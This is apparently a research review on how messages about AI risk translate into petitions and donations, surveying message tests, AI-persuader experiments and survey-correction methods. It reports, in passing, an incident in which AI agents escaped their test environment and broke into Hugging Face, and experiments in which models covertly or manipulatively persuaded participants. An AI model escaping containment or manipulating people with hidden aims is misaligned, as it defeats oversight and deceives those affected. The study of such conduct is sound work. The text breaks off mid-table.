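Even a full breakdown might not show which argument works best. If each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each. With roughly a quarter of them signing, the signing rates for two equally good arguments would differ by more than seven percentage points about one time in 20. The 11 arguments make 55 possible pairs, so two or three pairs would probably differ by that much by chance. A real advantage of three or four points would be valuable in a national campaign but could easily go unnoticed.

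In its funding proposal on Manifund, the lab planned to measure both intentions and real acts, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group, with about 1,600 people and eight conditions in each of two countries. One possible failure it listed was that messages might work in an experiment but not in the real world.

The lab's recent donors include the Climate Emergency Fund, according to the proposal. In its article, the lab praises the fund for moving more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, and urges other foundations to fund campaigns against data centres. This is a good reason for another team to repeat the trial, though it doesn't make the result wrong. The lab had also promised useful evidence to AI safety campaigners, who might have preferred a different answer.

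### Anger, fear and concern

Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action in the trial, ahead of fear and anxiety. Angry messages may make people more willing to act, or people who are inclined to protest may get angry more easily, in which case making a calm person angry wouldn't turn them into a protester. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read a calm or an angry version of the same argument.

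PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a study of how people share petitions about other causes on social media. Outraged posts spread further, which brought in more signatures, but among posts that had spread equally far, the outraged ones tended to get fewer. Phrases such as "we act now" and language about compassion or a shared identity went with more signatures, even though they didn't make posts spread. A campaign might therefore use anger to get attention and warmer language to get signatures. The study was about how posts are written, whereas the trial was about how readers feel, so the two results needn't conflict.

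The harm that worries people most may not be the one that gets them to act. According to the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), Social Change Lab's research found that people were most concerned about AI-enabled warfare, such as drones that operate without meaningful human oversight. The newsletter concludes from this that warfare is the issue most likely to prompt protest. That doesn't follow if people are most willing to act on environmental damage.

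### Choosing the best and the worst message

In the second main test, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 18 messages on six themes to 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw a few messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

This method stops people from rating every message highly, but it can't show how many people any message would move to act. Suppose 100 people each see the same three messages:

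| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| Harm to children | 35 | 30 | +5 |
| Extinction | 15 | 50 | −35 |

Each person picks one "best" and one "worst" message, so the scores in the last column always sum to zero. A message can come first simply because the others are worse, so the table could be the same whether 40 of these people would sign a petition after reading about jobs or none of them would sign anything.

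Fifteen people in the table found extinction the most compelling of the three messages, and they could be the only ones who would ever give money. This could be true even though extinction did worst in every demographic group, because a small minority who favor it could be spread across all the groups.

The American test did not include environmental harm among its six themes, which explains how jobs could win there and finish well behind the leader in Britain. It therefore neither supports nor contradicts the British result on the environment. Jobs beat extinction in both tests. CFG's *AI risk communication for public mobilization* notes that the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, a campaigning agency, co-authored the study. People who run mass campaigns know a lot about messages, but they may also be inclined to think the problem needs a mass campaign.

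Neither test can fully separate the effect of a harm from the effect of how the message about it was written. With 18 messages on six themes, an average of three per theme, one badly written message about extinction would strongly affect the result for that theme. The British trial is even more exposed to this problem because it had only 11 arguments for its whole range of harms.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. For each AI risk, the researchers wrote one story about an individual victim and another that gave the scale of the problem in statistics. All the stories raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it significantly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The reported results cover only concern, not whether people signed petitions or donated. Still,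 they suggest that campaigners could improve a weak extinction message without changing the subject, perhaps by telling the story of one family.

### What the other tests measured

Most other research on AI messages looks at worry or policy views.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, tested the common complaint that extinction messages draw attention away from the problems AI already causes. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, existential-risk narratives made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. The experiments recorded what people thought, but not what they did.

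An earlier study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, found that mass media items could raise awareness of existential risk among the American and Dutch public. Women and people with a bachelor's degree were more receptive. Greater awareness didn't increase the share who endorsed military involvement in AI development, so raising awareness doesn't necessarily change people's views on what to do, let alone their behaviour.

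Participants in Noah Wilson's pilot study, reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But only 21% were "much more concerned" and 32% "much more supportive", so most of the shifts were modest. Participants also judged their own change of mind right after reading the warnings, and some may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted. The study measured attitudes, so it doesn't show how many participants would have donated.

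In an online experiment by University of Ottawa economist Brodeur and colleagues, negative messages about AI's environmental impact also raised support for regulation and lowered support for government subsidies. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. The reported results cover policy views but do not include behaviour.

The most recent test is reported in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which covers focus groups held in late July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened, so researchers could see which sentences gained or lost their support. The firm recommends a three-step story that combines current and future harms. The story starts with current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm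 to children and privacy. It then describes the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it ends with future catastrophes. Engagious reports that this order works with men and women of both ideologies.

The advice is sensible and would let campaigners talk about extinction without opening with it. But focus groups are small, and a dial rating is even weaker evidence that someone will donate than a survey answer is. To show that the order matters, researchers would have to present the same three steps in reverse to other participants.

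### The case against leading with extinction

CFG states the case bluntly: communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation. It offers three psychological reasons:

- People avoid thinking about their own death, so they push the message away.
- People are bad at imagining exponential growth. If something grows from 1 to 2 this year, a person who expects it to keep adding 1 a year will predict 11 after ten years. If it keeps doubling, it will reach 1,024. Warnings about rapidly improving AI can therefore sound absurd.
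- Extinction lacks what the paper calls "self-referential anchors", or points of contact with a person's own life. Most people know somebody who could lose a job, but nobody has met a victim of human extinction.

These explanations are plausible, but asking people to pick the best and worst messages doesn't test them. If the second explanation were the main one, for instance, a short lesson on doubling should make the extinction message more effective.

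Another possible reason is that people feel powerless. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for people who communicate about AI, recommends emphasising how humans are involved in designing and using AI, so that the public sees it can influence the technology. It also recommends giving concrete examples of harm to communities. This advice is much easier to apply to a planned data centre than to superintelligence.

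Behaviour outside the laboratory suggests the same. According to Waging Nonviolence, Seattle residents generated more than 96,000 emails to the city council before it adopted a moratorium on data centres. ControlAI's users sent about 160,000 messages across two countries in all of 2025. The comparison is rough because it counts messages rather than people. Seattle's residents also had a local decision to influence, so the wording of the campaigns' appeals may explain little of the difference.

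Messages about near harms could lose some of their power to mobilise people if a political party adopts them. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States in late 2024. It concludes that politicising AI reduces the issue's potential to mobilise people, which would help explain why politicians have hesitated to raise it. Data centres have mostly avoided becoming a partisan issue so far. In a Gallup survey cited by Waging Nonviolence, 71% of Americans opposed having one in their local area, and Republicans, Democrats and independents all rejected them.

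### Replies from the other side

Campaigners who warn about extinction may not need to persuade the average person, because a message that fails with most of the public could still work on a few hundred legislators if they have time to hear the full argument. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 lawmakers on the risk of extinction and that more than 60 British parliamentarians support its campaign. This doesn't prove that warning politicians about extinction works better than other messages would, because nobody has tried a different message on a similar group.

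The charity has also reached the wider public. It reports over 150 million views of its content and 140,000 signatures on its open statement, slightly more signatures than the Future of Life Institute's statement had by spring 2026. That is roughly one signature for every 1,000 views, but the share of viewers who signed is probably higher because many people will have watched more than once.

The same reply applies to donors. Suppose a charity sends out two messages about AI risk, one on the environment and one on extinction, to 100,000 people each. After the environmental message, 5,000 people sign a petition and ten give $50 each to AI safety research, for a total of $500. After the extinction message, 700 people sign, but 40 give $250 each, for a total of $10,000. These numbers are invented, but the published tests don't rule them out. If the charity chose the message with the higher average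 willingness to act, it would send the environmental one and raise $500 instead of $10,000.

People who join a campaign over one harm may also not support work on another. Residents who oppose a data centre next door, for example, may not support AI safety research. If the British scores are proportional to the number of people each message moves, which is a generous assumption, then 14 people act after an extinction message for every 100 who act after an environmental one. If all 14 support AI safety research, the environmental message produces more supporters only if more than 14% of its recruits do the same. If only half of the 14 do, the threshold falls to 7%.

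Nobody seems to have measured this share, and it could be above or below the threshold. A person who gets angry about a data centre may read more about AI companies and start to worry about what they are building. Or they may win their campaign and lose interest in AI. Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings about extinction leave other concerns intact, which is little help in judging whether other concerns lead people to worry about extinction. A researcher could test this by going back to people six months after they signed a data-centre petition and asking them to support a safety organisation.

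How useful a message is also depends on the campaign's goal. A moratorium on data centres may help slow AI down regardless of why people supported it, but it does very little to fund research on controlling AI systems.

The tests may also be out of date, since both of the main ones took place before the break-in at Hugging Face. That incident gave the risk of losing control over AI a date, a culprit and a named victim, which weakens the objection that the danger is too remote to picture. By 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported that a majority feared extinction. But Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had also been in the news that month, so a September poll can't separate the effect of the break-in from that of the warnings. A single poll also can't show that fear has risen, and the share of people who think AI is moving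 too fast had hardly changed since February.

Wiblin (2026), who writes for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that most people already want AI developed more carefully, but that it "isn't yet extremely important to them". In Wiblin's view, politicians fear being blamed for a disaster that voters had warned them about, so the public should warn them about catastrophe directly, which a message about data centres wouldn't do.

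The best evidence for this side is the rush of sign-ups to PauseAI UK in September, which followed Coxon's warning about extinction, the subject that had come last in both tests. But the messenger may have mattered more than the message, because Coxon had just given up a job at an AI company. Brodeur found little difference between scientists and journalists as messengers, but neither group had done that. A campaign that printed Coxon's words in a leaflet shouldn't expect the same response.

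## When persuasion changes minds, does behaviour follow?

Persuasion can get people to act as well as agree, but the messages that change the most minds don't reliably produce the most action. The evidence comes from other causes, such as child poverty and climate change. No published experiment on AI safety seems to report each message's effect on both attitudes and real signatures or donations.

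### Real petitions and AI persuaders

The most direct test used AI models as the persuaders. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two preregistered studies with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Participants first rated how much they supported a petition and the organisation behind it. Most then chatted by text, for about seven minutes on average, with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling or fluoride. Everyone then rated the petition again and could sign it.

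The researchers counted a signature only if the participant opened the petition form, entered their first name, last name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and clicked "Sign this petition". Participants could give up at any point. The details went to the petition website and the researchers didn't store them, so they presumably couldn't tell if someone gave a false name. Even so, completing the form is much better evidence than ticking a box in a survey.

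The first study also measured giving. Each participant received a random bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4 and could donate any part of it to the organisation. They could then raise up to £3 more for it by clicking a button, at 3p a click, and could redirect the money raised to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In the second study, participants decided whether £0.25 of the researchers' money should go to the organisation, GiveWell or neither.

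The studies used ten different petitions, eight in each study, and none was about AI safety. The closest in subject was the campaign group Liberty's petition against facial recognition. The closest in the scale of the threat was a petition on nuclear war, which appeared only in the first study.

The conversations raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Donations rose by 8p, or 4.9% of the bonus. Participants also made 2.3 more clicks, worth about 7p, but this increase was no longer significant when the petition about child poverty was excluded.

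Behaviour even seems to have changed more than attitudes. In the second study, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, which is at least 0.39 standard deviations, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.5. In the health experiments that Webb and Sheeran pooled, by contrast, treatments changed intentions more than behaviour. The design may explain some of the difference, because the models' arguments were for one particular act, which participants could do a moment later.

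### Why facts won agreement but fewer signatures

The second study compared eight strategies for the conversation. One gave people facts and expert findings about the issue. Others stirred emotion, asked people to imagine regretting inaction, or led them through a series of small commitments. Another, called "implementation intentions", helped them plan when, where and how they would act. The last let the model use any combination of the others.

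Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support but the worst for raising signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the combined strategy, 21.2 for planning and 20.6 for escalating commitments. In the first study, the prompt that supplied facts raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a set of random prompts, but signing rose by 12 points with the facts and 13 without them.

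Participants' own reports fit this pattern. In the first study, the conversations that people said they learned more from also tended to raise support more (a correlation of 0.87), but they did not tend to have a larger effect on signing (−0.15).

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing persuasion from mobilisation. Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. If people sign only when their support is at least 6 on a seven-point scale, a conversation that lifts 100 sceptics from 2 to 4 will produce no signatures. A conversation that gets 100 supporters to open the form straight away could produce 100 signatures without changing anyone's opinion. Supporters may already know the facts and need a reason to act now.

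The researchers checked whether strong supporters were already too near the top of the scale to rise, and concluded that this didn't explain the result. The comparison of supporters with everyone else was exploratory, though, so it needs repeating.

### How much can a correlation of 0.05 show?

Effects on attitudes did not predict effects on signing, which may worry campaigners who test messages. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the first study's 15 conditions (five AI models, each with three kinds of persuasive prompt) and 0.18 across the second study's eight strategies.

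These figures are much less precise than the sample sizes suggest, because each condition counts as a single point. To be statistically significant, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.51 with 15 points and 0.71 with eight. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 points and −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight. A near-perfect correlation between attitudes and signing is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

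Small differences between conditions make a link between attitude change and behaviour harder to find. The first study had about 430 people per condition, so chance alone would typically shift a condition's signing rate by about two percentage points. If only a third of the variation in signing effects were real, even a perfect underlying match would produce a correlation of about 0.58. The second study's test for differences between strategies gave 22.4, where chance alone would give about 7. Perhaps two-thirds of its variation was therefore real, but it had only eight data points.

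The correlations also exclude the control group. Persuasive conversations raised both support and signing compared with neutral ones, so a campaigner who used attitudes only to judge whether a message worked better than no message would have been right on average. But attitudes were of little use for choosing between messages that worked.

The correlations also do not show that a person's attitude is unrelated to whether they sign. In this invented example, 100 people hear each of two messages.

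| | Facts | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| People who change their minds | 40 | 10 |
| Of these, sign | 20 (50%) | 5 (50%) |
| People who don't change their minds | 60 | 90 |
| Of these, sign | 10 (17%) | 25 (28%) |
| **Total signatures** | **30** | **30** |

With either message, people who change their minds are more likely to sign than people who don't. But the message that changes four times as many minds doesn't bring in more signatures, because people who don't change their minds are more likely to sign if they get the other message.

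Another result from the second study is more convincing than the correlations. Every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points, although the effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations and some were too small to distinguish from zero. A message can therefore get many people to act while hardly changing what they think. If the study had measured only attitudes, some of these strategies would have appeared to fail.

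Messages can change actions more than beliefs, but the reverse can also happen. In one of three comparisons in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), AI models instructed to manipulate people multiplied by 4.8 the odds that a person's belief grew stronger, but by only 1.5 the odds that they took an action involving money.

### Asking for a £1 bonus

Two months later, the last of four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI model could raise more money than professional canvassers. The 18 canvassers came from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They and the AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, each held text conversations with members of the public, who could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers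 raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

The AI raised more per person than the canvassers did because the share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher and those who gave donated about 13p more on average.

The model had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, which complicates the idea that information changes minds but not behaviour. Telling people who already care how bad a problem is may have little effect, but telling them what £1 buys can remove a reason for not giving. But the experiment tested only this strategy, so it can't show that another would have raised less. In the petition study, the similar strategy of explaining what individual actions achieve did no better than planning or escalating commitments.

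The results also give some support to attitude tests. In a separate experiment on policy issues, the AI had shifted attitudes by 5.9 points more than canvassers from the same kind of fundraising work, so the better persuader on attitudes was also the better fundraiser. This is only one comparison, and the topics and instructions differed.

When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect on giving from either the AI or the canvassers. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7p to 1.4p, and the margin of error rules out a lead of more than about a third of the original. The effect on attitudes in the other three experiments also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. A charity that wants monthly donors would therefore have to keep asking, or sign people up while they are still willing.

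### Seventeen ways to promote climate action

Climate researchers have compared more messages and more kinds of action than anyone has for AI. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 short interventions or to a video about tying knots. A megastudy tests many interventions at once on the same outcomes, which makes them easier to compare.

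Participants could write a message that the researchers would deliver to their representative. They could also divide $10 between themselves and an environmental organisation, although the researchers paid out the choices of only 100 people. The control group gave away an average of about $4.80, but each person had only about a one in 300 chance of a payout, so the expected cost of that choice was less than 2 cents. The petition measure was weaker still, because participants only reported whether they had signed.

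Intentions looked stronger than actions here too. In the control group, 65% committed to attending climate marches, while 41% wrote to a representative and 19% said they had signed the petition. But the 65% seems to include some lukewarm answers, since Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplement to the study, *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, reports an average commitment of only 38 on a scale from 0 ("definitely not") to 100 ("definitely yes").

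The best intervention depended on the action. The table shows five of the 17 interventions, with changes relative to the control group. The changes in letter writing were converted from odds ratios.

| Intervention | Willingness to join a campaign (0–100) | Share writing a letter | Donation out of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of collective action and its emotional rewards | +9 | +2 points (not significant) | +$0.70 |
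| Keeping America's nature pure and sacred | +8 | +2 points (not significant) | +$0.70 |
| Writing a letter to a child about the future | +7 | −5 points | +$0.50 |
| Taking a climate activist's perspective | +5 | −4 points | +$0.60 |
| Protecting the American way of life | +3 | +6 points | +$0.40 |

A campaign that chose its message by how willing people said they were to join would have picked a good message for donations, but it would have missed the patriotic message, which produced the most letters. Writing to a child made people more willing to join a campaign but less likely to write to a politician, possibly because they were tired of writing letters.

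Across all 17 interventions in Goldwert and Vlasceanu's tables, effects on willingness to join a campaign have a correlation of about 0.6 with effects on donations and close to zero with effects on letters. The correlation with donations is statistically significant, but it may be a little too high because the same people answered both questions, so a group that happened to include more generous people would score higher on both. Still, it suggests that the near-zero correlations in the petition study don't hold generally. Stated willingness may predict fairly well whether people will give away a small windfall, but poorly whether they will do something that takes effort.

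*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, an earlier experiment in 63 countries by Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, also found that the effort a behaviour requires matters. No intervention increased the most demanding behaviour measured, a task that led to real tree planting, and several reduced it. Of the interventions tested, writing to a future generation raised support for climate policy the most.

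The American results partly fit the mobilisation explanation. Eight interventions increased political action among Democrats, who mostly started out more engaged, and none did among Republicans. But the sample had fewer Republicans, and for most interventions the difference between the parties was not significant. Appeals to purity raised financial support among Republicans, so a message can sometimes reach people outside a cause's usual base.

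People also did less when the request came later in the survey. Adjusting for this raised participation by about five points, almost as much as the best message raised political action.

These were all short online tests, but a moral appeal can also affect what people do over several weeks. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, people who received moral arguments recorded civic and political climate actions at a 34% higher rate than the control group. Participants logged their own actions, which could be as small as looking up information.

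### When a message changes beliefs and nothing else

A test on farmed animal welfare shows the pattern that campaigners fear. Rethink Priorities ran it in the second wave of its *Pulse* survey with FarmKind, which encourages donations to farmed animal charities. *Should farmed animal donation appeals de-emphasize diet change?* reports that respondents saw either no message, a message about how much good a small donation can do, or the same message with an assurance that they needn't change their diet.

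Both messages raised the perceived impact of donating $25 a month by about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale. Interest in donating rose very slightly. Respondents could also ask for a link to information on how to donate, but neither message reliably increased the share who asked for one.

Rethink Priorities puts little weight on that last result, for good reasons. The offer came after a delay, was unconnected to the message and deliberately included no encouragement. Some people may have mistaken it for spam. With about 1,870 people per group, the study could also have missed a real increase of one or two percentage points. If a fifth of each group had asked for the link, chance alone could have produced a difference of two and a half points.

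The Save the Children experiment is still a useful contrast. Participants in both experiments heard that donations work, but in one they read a short paragraph and then received a neutral offer, while in the other they had a ten-minute conversation that led straight to a decision about money. Believing that a donation does good may not be enough to make people give if nobody asks them to.

### What carries over to AI safety

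The results weaken the case for choosing an AI safety message by how much it worries people or how compelling they find it. Extinction messages, which came last in both main tests, might rank differently if the tests measured signatures or donations. The evidence from other causes doesn't imply that they would do better, but it does mean that a low score on an attitude test is a poor reason to drop a message permanently.

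When a cause already has many sympathisers, mobilising them looks like a better strategy than persuading opponents. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Loh and Ren*, make this argument about climate change, which 73% of Americans believe is happening and about 14% deny. The split is similar for AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards and 9% opposed them. If one in ten of those supporters signed a petition, it would gain about as many signatures as if every opponent changed their mind and signed.

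However, many of the 86% may not meet the petition study's definition of a supporter. The study counted only people who scored above 5 out of 7 on a specific petition, which is a stricter test than backing a general policy in a poll.

The finding about facts may apply least well to AI safety. Most British adults know what child poverty is and have heard of Save the Children, so more facts may give them little more reason to act. Few people know what AI safety research involves or which charities pay for it, so many may need some information before a request to donate makes sense. A campaign that left it out could lose people who would have given.

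The size of the effects probably won't carry over either. Researchers paid the participants for their time, and most charities can't get strangers to spend seven minutes talking about a petition. Suppose a charity invites 100,000 people to chat with an AI model and 1% accept. At the second study's average effect, those 1,000 conversations would bring in about 197 extra signatures. Switching from the worst strategy to the best would add 75, while raising the share who accept from 1% to 2% would add another 197. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage is the main obstacle.

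AI safety groups would also face a problem that animal charities don't. In the petition study, the models' purpose was hidden, and a group that warns about manipulative AI could hardly use that tactic without damaging its reputation. Openly using an AI model to raise money for AI safety might be less persuasive, or it might be unusually convincing. Neither study of AI persuaders tested this.

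## Which study designs bring answers closer to behaviour?

Most surveys on AI safety record only what people say. Researchers can improve on this by correcting the answers or by recording what people do. The best way to correct answers is to ask people how sure they are, but researchers need some real donations to know how large the correction should be. The problem with real-money studies is that giving away a small survey bonus is much easier than giving $50 from a bank account.

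### Correcting what people say

Before asking about payment, a researcher can warn respondents that people often promise more in surveys than they pay, and ask them not to do the same. Economists call this warning cheap talk. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) pooled 67 studies and found that the warning lowers stated amounts by about 20% on average. Crane reports a figure from Penn and Hu's earlier review, a 41% cut in the difference between stated and real spending. The two figures are consistent. If people say $20 and pay $10, removing 41% of the $10 difference leaves a stated amount of $15.90, which is about 20% lower than $20 but still 59% higher than what they pay.

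Cheap talk works better for public goods, and when it comes with a reminder of people's budgets and the other things they could buy. *A comparison of approaches to mitigate hypothetical bias* (Champ, Moore and Bishop, 2009) found that it worked only for inexperienced people. That limit would matter little for AI safety, since almost nobody has experience of giving to it. But answers given after cheap talk matched real payments at only some of the amounts tested, whereas using a question about how certain people were produced a match at all of them.

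Researchers using a certainty question ask everyone who says yes to a donation how sure they are, from 1 to 10, that they would really pay, and then count unsure answers as no. *Accounting for Respondent Uncertainty to Improve Willingness-to-Pay Estimates* (Moore, Bishop and colleagues, 2009) used data from a mailing to residents of Madison, Wisconsin, about a project to establish a wild flock of whooping cranes, an endangered bird. Donations would buy radio transmitters so that staff could find and rescue cranes in trouble. Some residents answered a hypothetical donation question. Others received a real request and had to enclose a cheque if they said yes.

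The estimated average donation was $69.38 in the hypothetical group and $21.21 in the real one. When the researchers counted every yes with a certainty of 7 or less as a no, the hypothetical estimate fell and didn't differ significantly from the real one.

This success is partly circular, because the researchers chose the cutoff that best matched the real donations. In other studies the best cutoff has ranged from 7 to 10, and a survey on AI safety without real donations has no data for choosing one. Suppose 30% of a sample say they would donate, and of these, half circle 8 or more and a fifth circle 10. The corrected figure is 15% if researchers accept 8 and above, but 6% if they accept only 10. Crane reports that certainty questions removed 99% of the difference between stated and real spending, but some of that result may come from cutoffs chosen in this way.

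Moore and colleagues also tried to do without a cutoff. They assumed that respondents don't know whether they would pay, only how likely it is, and say yes if the chance is above some minimum *m*. The ten certainty levels then divide up the range from *m* to 100%. The highest chance that goes with level *c* is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × (1^λ + 2^λ + … + *c*^λ) / (1^λ + 2^λ + … + 10^λ)

where λ makes the upper levels cover more of the range than the lower ones. The best fit was *m* = 0.16 and λ = 2.51, which gives roughly these chances:

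| Certainty circled | Implied chance of really donating |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 16–25% |
| 6 | 25–32% |
| 7 | 32–42% |
| 8 | 42–56% |
| 9 | 56–75% |
| 10 | 75–100% |

According to this model, people said yes even when their chance of paying was as low as one in six. Anyone who circled 7 or less would probably not have paid, which may be why that cutoff worked. The model needed no real donations, but its average fell between $21.21 and $69.38, so it removed only part of the overstatement.

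People who said yes but might not have paid tended to support broad ideals, such as animals' right to exist. Those who would probably have paid were more likely to say that the crane programme was worth the money to them, and more of them had already given time or money to environmental causes. A survey on AI safety should therefore ask respondents whether a particular charity is worth $50 to them, as well as whether preventing extinction matters.

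Overstatement may also come from a minority of respondents. Champ and Bishop (2001), in *Donation Payment Mechanisms and Contingent Valuation*, estimated that 80% of respondents to a hypothetical donation question had answered in line with what they would really do. They predicted this figure rather than observing what the same people gave.

Respondents may answer more carefully if they think their answers matter, which economists call consequentiality. Crane reports that stressing the importance of honest answers removed 95% of the difference between stated and real spending. But this figure, like the one for certainty questions, comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways. A funder could tell people that it will use the survey to decide whether to open a public fund for AI safety, if that is true. But people who want the fund to exist could then say they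 would give $50 to help bring it about, and leave the giving to others. A vote on a household tax avoids this problem.

Researchers can also ask people to promise to answer honestly. Xhakollari et al. list a solemn oath as one method and honesty priming, in which people see words related to honesty before they answer, as another. The pledge can also come after the payment question, as in *Contingent valuation responses and hypothetical bias* (2012), a study in Chiang Mai, Thailand. A pledge should help most with people who say yes to look good, but it does little for someone who sincerely expects to donate and then forgets.

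Indirect questions reduce the pressure to look good by asking what other people would pay, a method that Xhakollari et al. list as inferred valuation. The answers depend on what people believe about others. In the 125-country climate survey, respondents guessed on average that 43% of their compatriots would contribute, while 69% said they would themselves. The guess may predict real payments better, but nobody had to pay, so the survey can't show whether it does.

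Researchers can also ask about feelings instead of amounts. Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*, asked participants how they felt about donating to a particular charity. Greenpeace did best overall, but the National Rifle Association appealed more to people who felt strongly about the right to bear arms. Such answers can help a fundraiser decide which charity to show to whom, although the donations were hypothetical.

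All these corrections aim to make survey answers match real donations, which is what a fundraiser needs. A government deciding how much to spend on safety needs to know how much people value it, and real donations can understate that because people leave others to pay. Loomis (2014) also raises this problem. Moore and colleagues point out that if only 10% of public television viewers contribute, the other 90% may still benefit from the programmes.

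### Recording what people do

The simplest way to record giving is to hand people a bonus that they can keep or give away. In two experiments, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*) let about 1,300 Americans divide $0.10 between themselves and several charities. Appeals written by an AI model raised slightly more than appeals written by people. The researchers paid out the money as participants had divided it, but ten cents is so little that the choice is weak evidence of either selfishness or commitment.

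Some researchers only pretend to pass donations on. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, participants could give up part of a guaranteed bonus ($3 in the United States) after the researchers led them to believe that local civic groups were partners in the study. The choice is real for participants who believe such a story, but others may keep the money because they suspect a trick.

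With a lottery, researchers can afford to let participants make decisions about larger sums. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how much of the prize would go to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. However, if 1,000 people enter a lottery for one such prize, promising to give £47 costs each of them only 4.7p on average.

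In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, participants divided £200 between two medical charities. The researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision, donating £160 to one charity and £40 to the other. Participants could not keep any of the money, so the task shows which charity people prefer but not whether they would give up anything for either.

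Participants can also earn money for a charity by doing a dull task. In the clicking task that Hackenburg and colleagues used, someone who clicked once a second would raise £1.80 a minute. Raising money this way is far easier than raising it from friends, and the task may also favour people with spare time or those who like to finish what they start.

Signing a petition or clicking a link costs participants no money, so researchers can record these actions on a large scale. A petition is better evidence if people have to complete a real form, as they did in that study. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a trial, run with Extinction Rebellion, that recorded clicks on links to local climate talks among over 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Telling people to come drew more clicks than asking them, especially beside images of climate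 damage. Facebook users can scroll past a post, so this is closer to ordinary campaigning than a paid survey is. But people who click may not attend. If one post brings 300 clicks and six attendees, and another brings 200 clicks and ten attendees, researchers who count only clicks will pick the wrong post.

A follow-up some weeks later shows whether people still act once the conversation is over. In the Save the Children experiment, a follow-up showed that the effect on giving had faded. Some participants don't return, though, and those who do may be more generous. To reduce this problem, researchers can use a charity's donation records to count gifts from everyone in the original groups.

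Field trials within a charity's own appeals come closest to what fundraisers want to know. The charity divides its mailing list at random, sends each half a different email and counts the gifts. *Donor's Voice experiments* describes a plan to test whether a sentence about what donations had provided changes the share of people who give and the average gift. The charity involved kept the final say over the plan. People on a mailing list have already shown some interest, so a good result may not carry over to the general public.

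### Real gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

At least one experiment has let members of the public give real money to an AI safety organisation. *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving* (Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes, 2022) included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) among six charities. The study examined what explains the choice between charities whose work is very likely to succeed and charities with a small chance of preventing something terrible, and AI was not its subject.

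The "sure-thing" charities provided deworming, cash transfers and malaria nets. The "probabilistic" ones were MIRI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Health Security, which works on epidemics. Participants knew that Giving What We Can, a group that promotes effective charities, had recommended all six.

The researchers recruited 1,506 British adults through Prolific and excluded 261 who got more than one comprehension or attention question wrong. Participants earned 75p for filling in three questionnaires. Most then saw one charity of each kind, drawn at random, and could give some or all of the 75p to one of them or keep it. Later they earned up to 98p more in tasks that involved risk, saw a single random charity and decided again.

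| | Sure-thing charities | Probabilistic charities, including MIRI |
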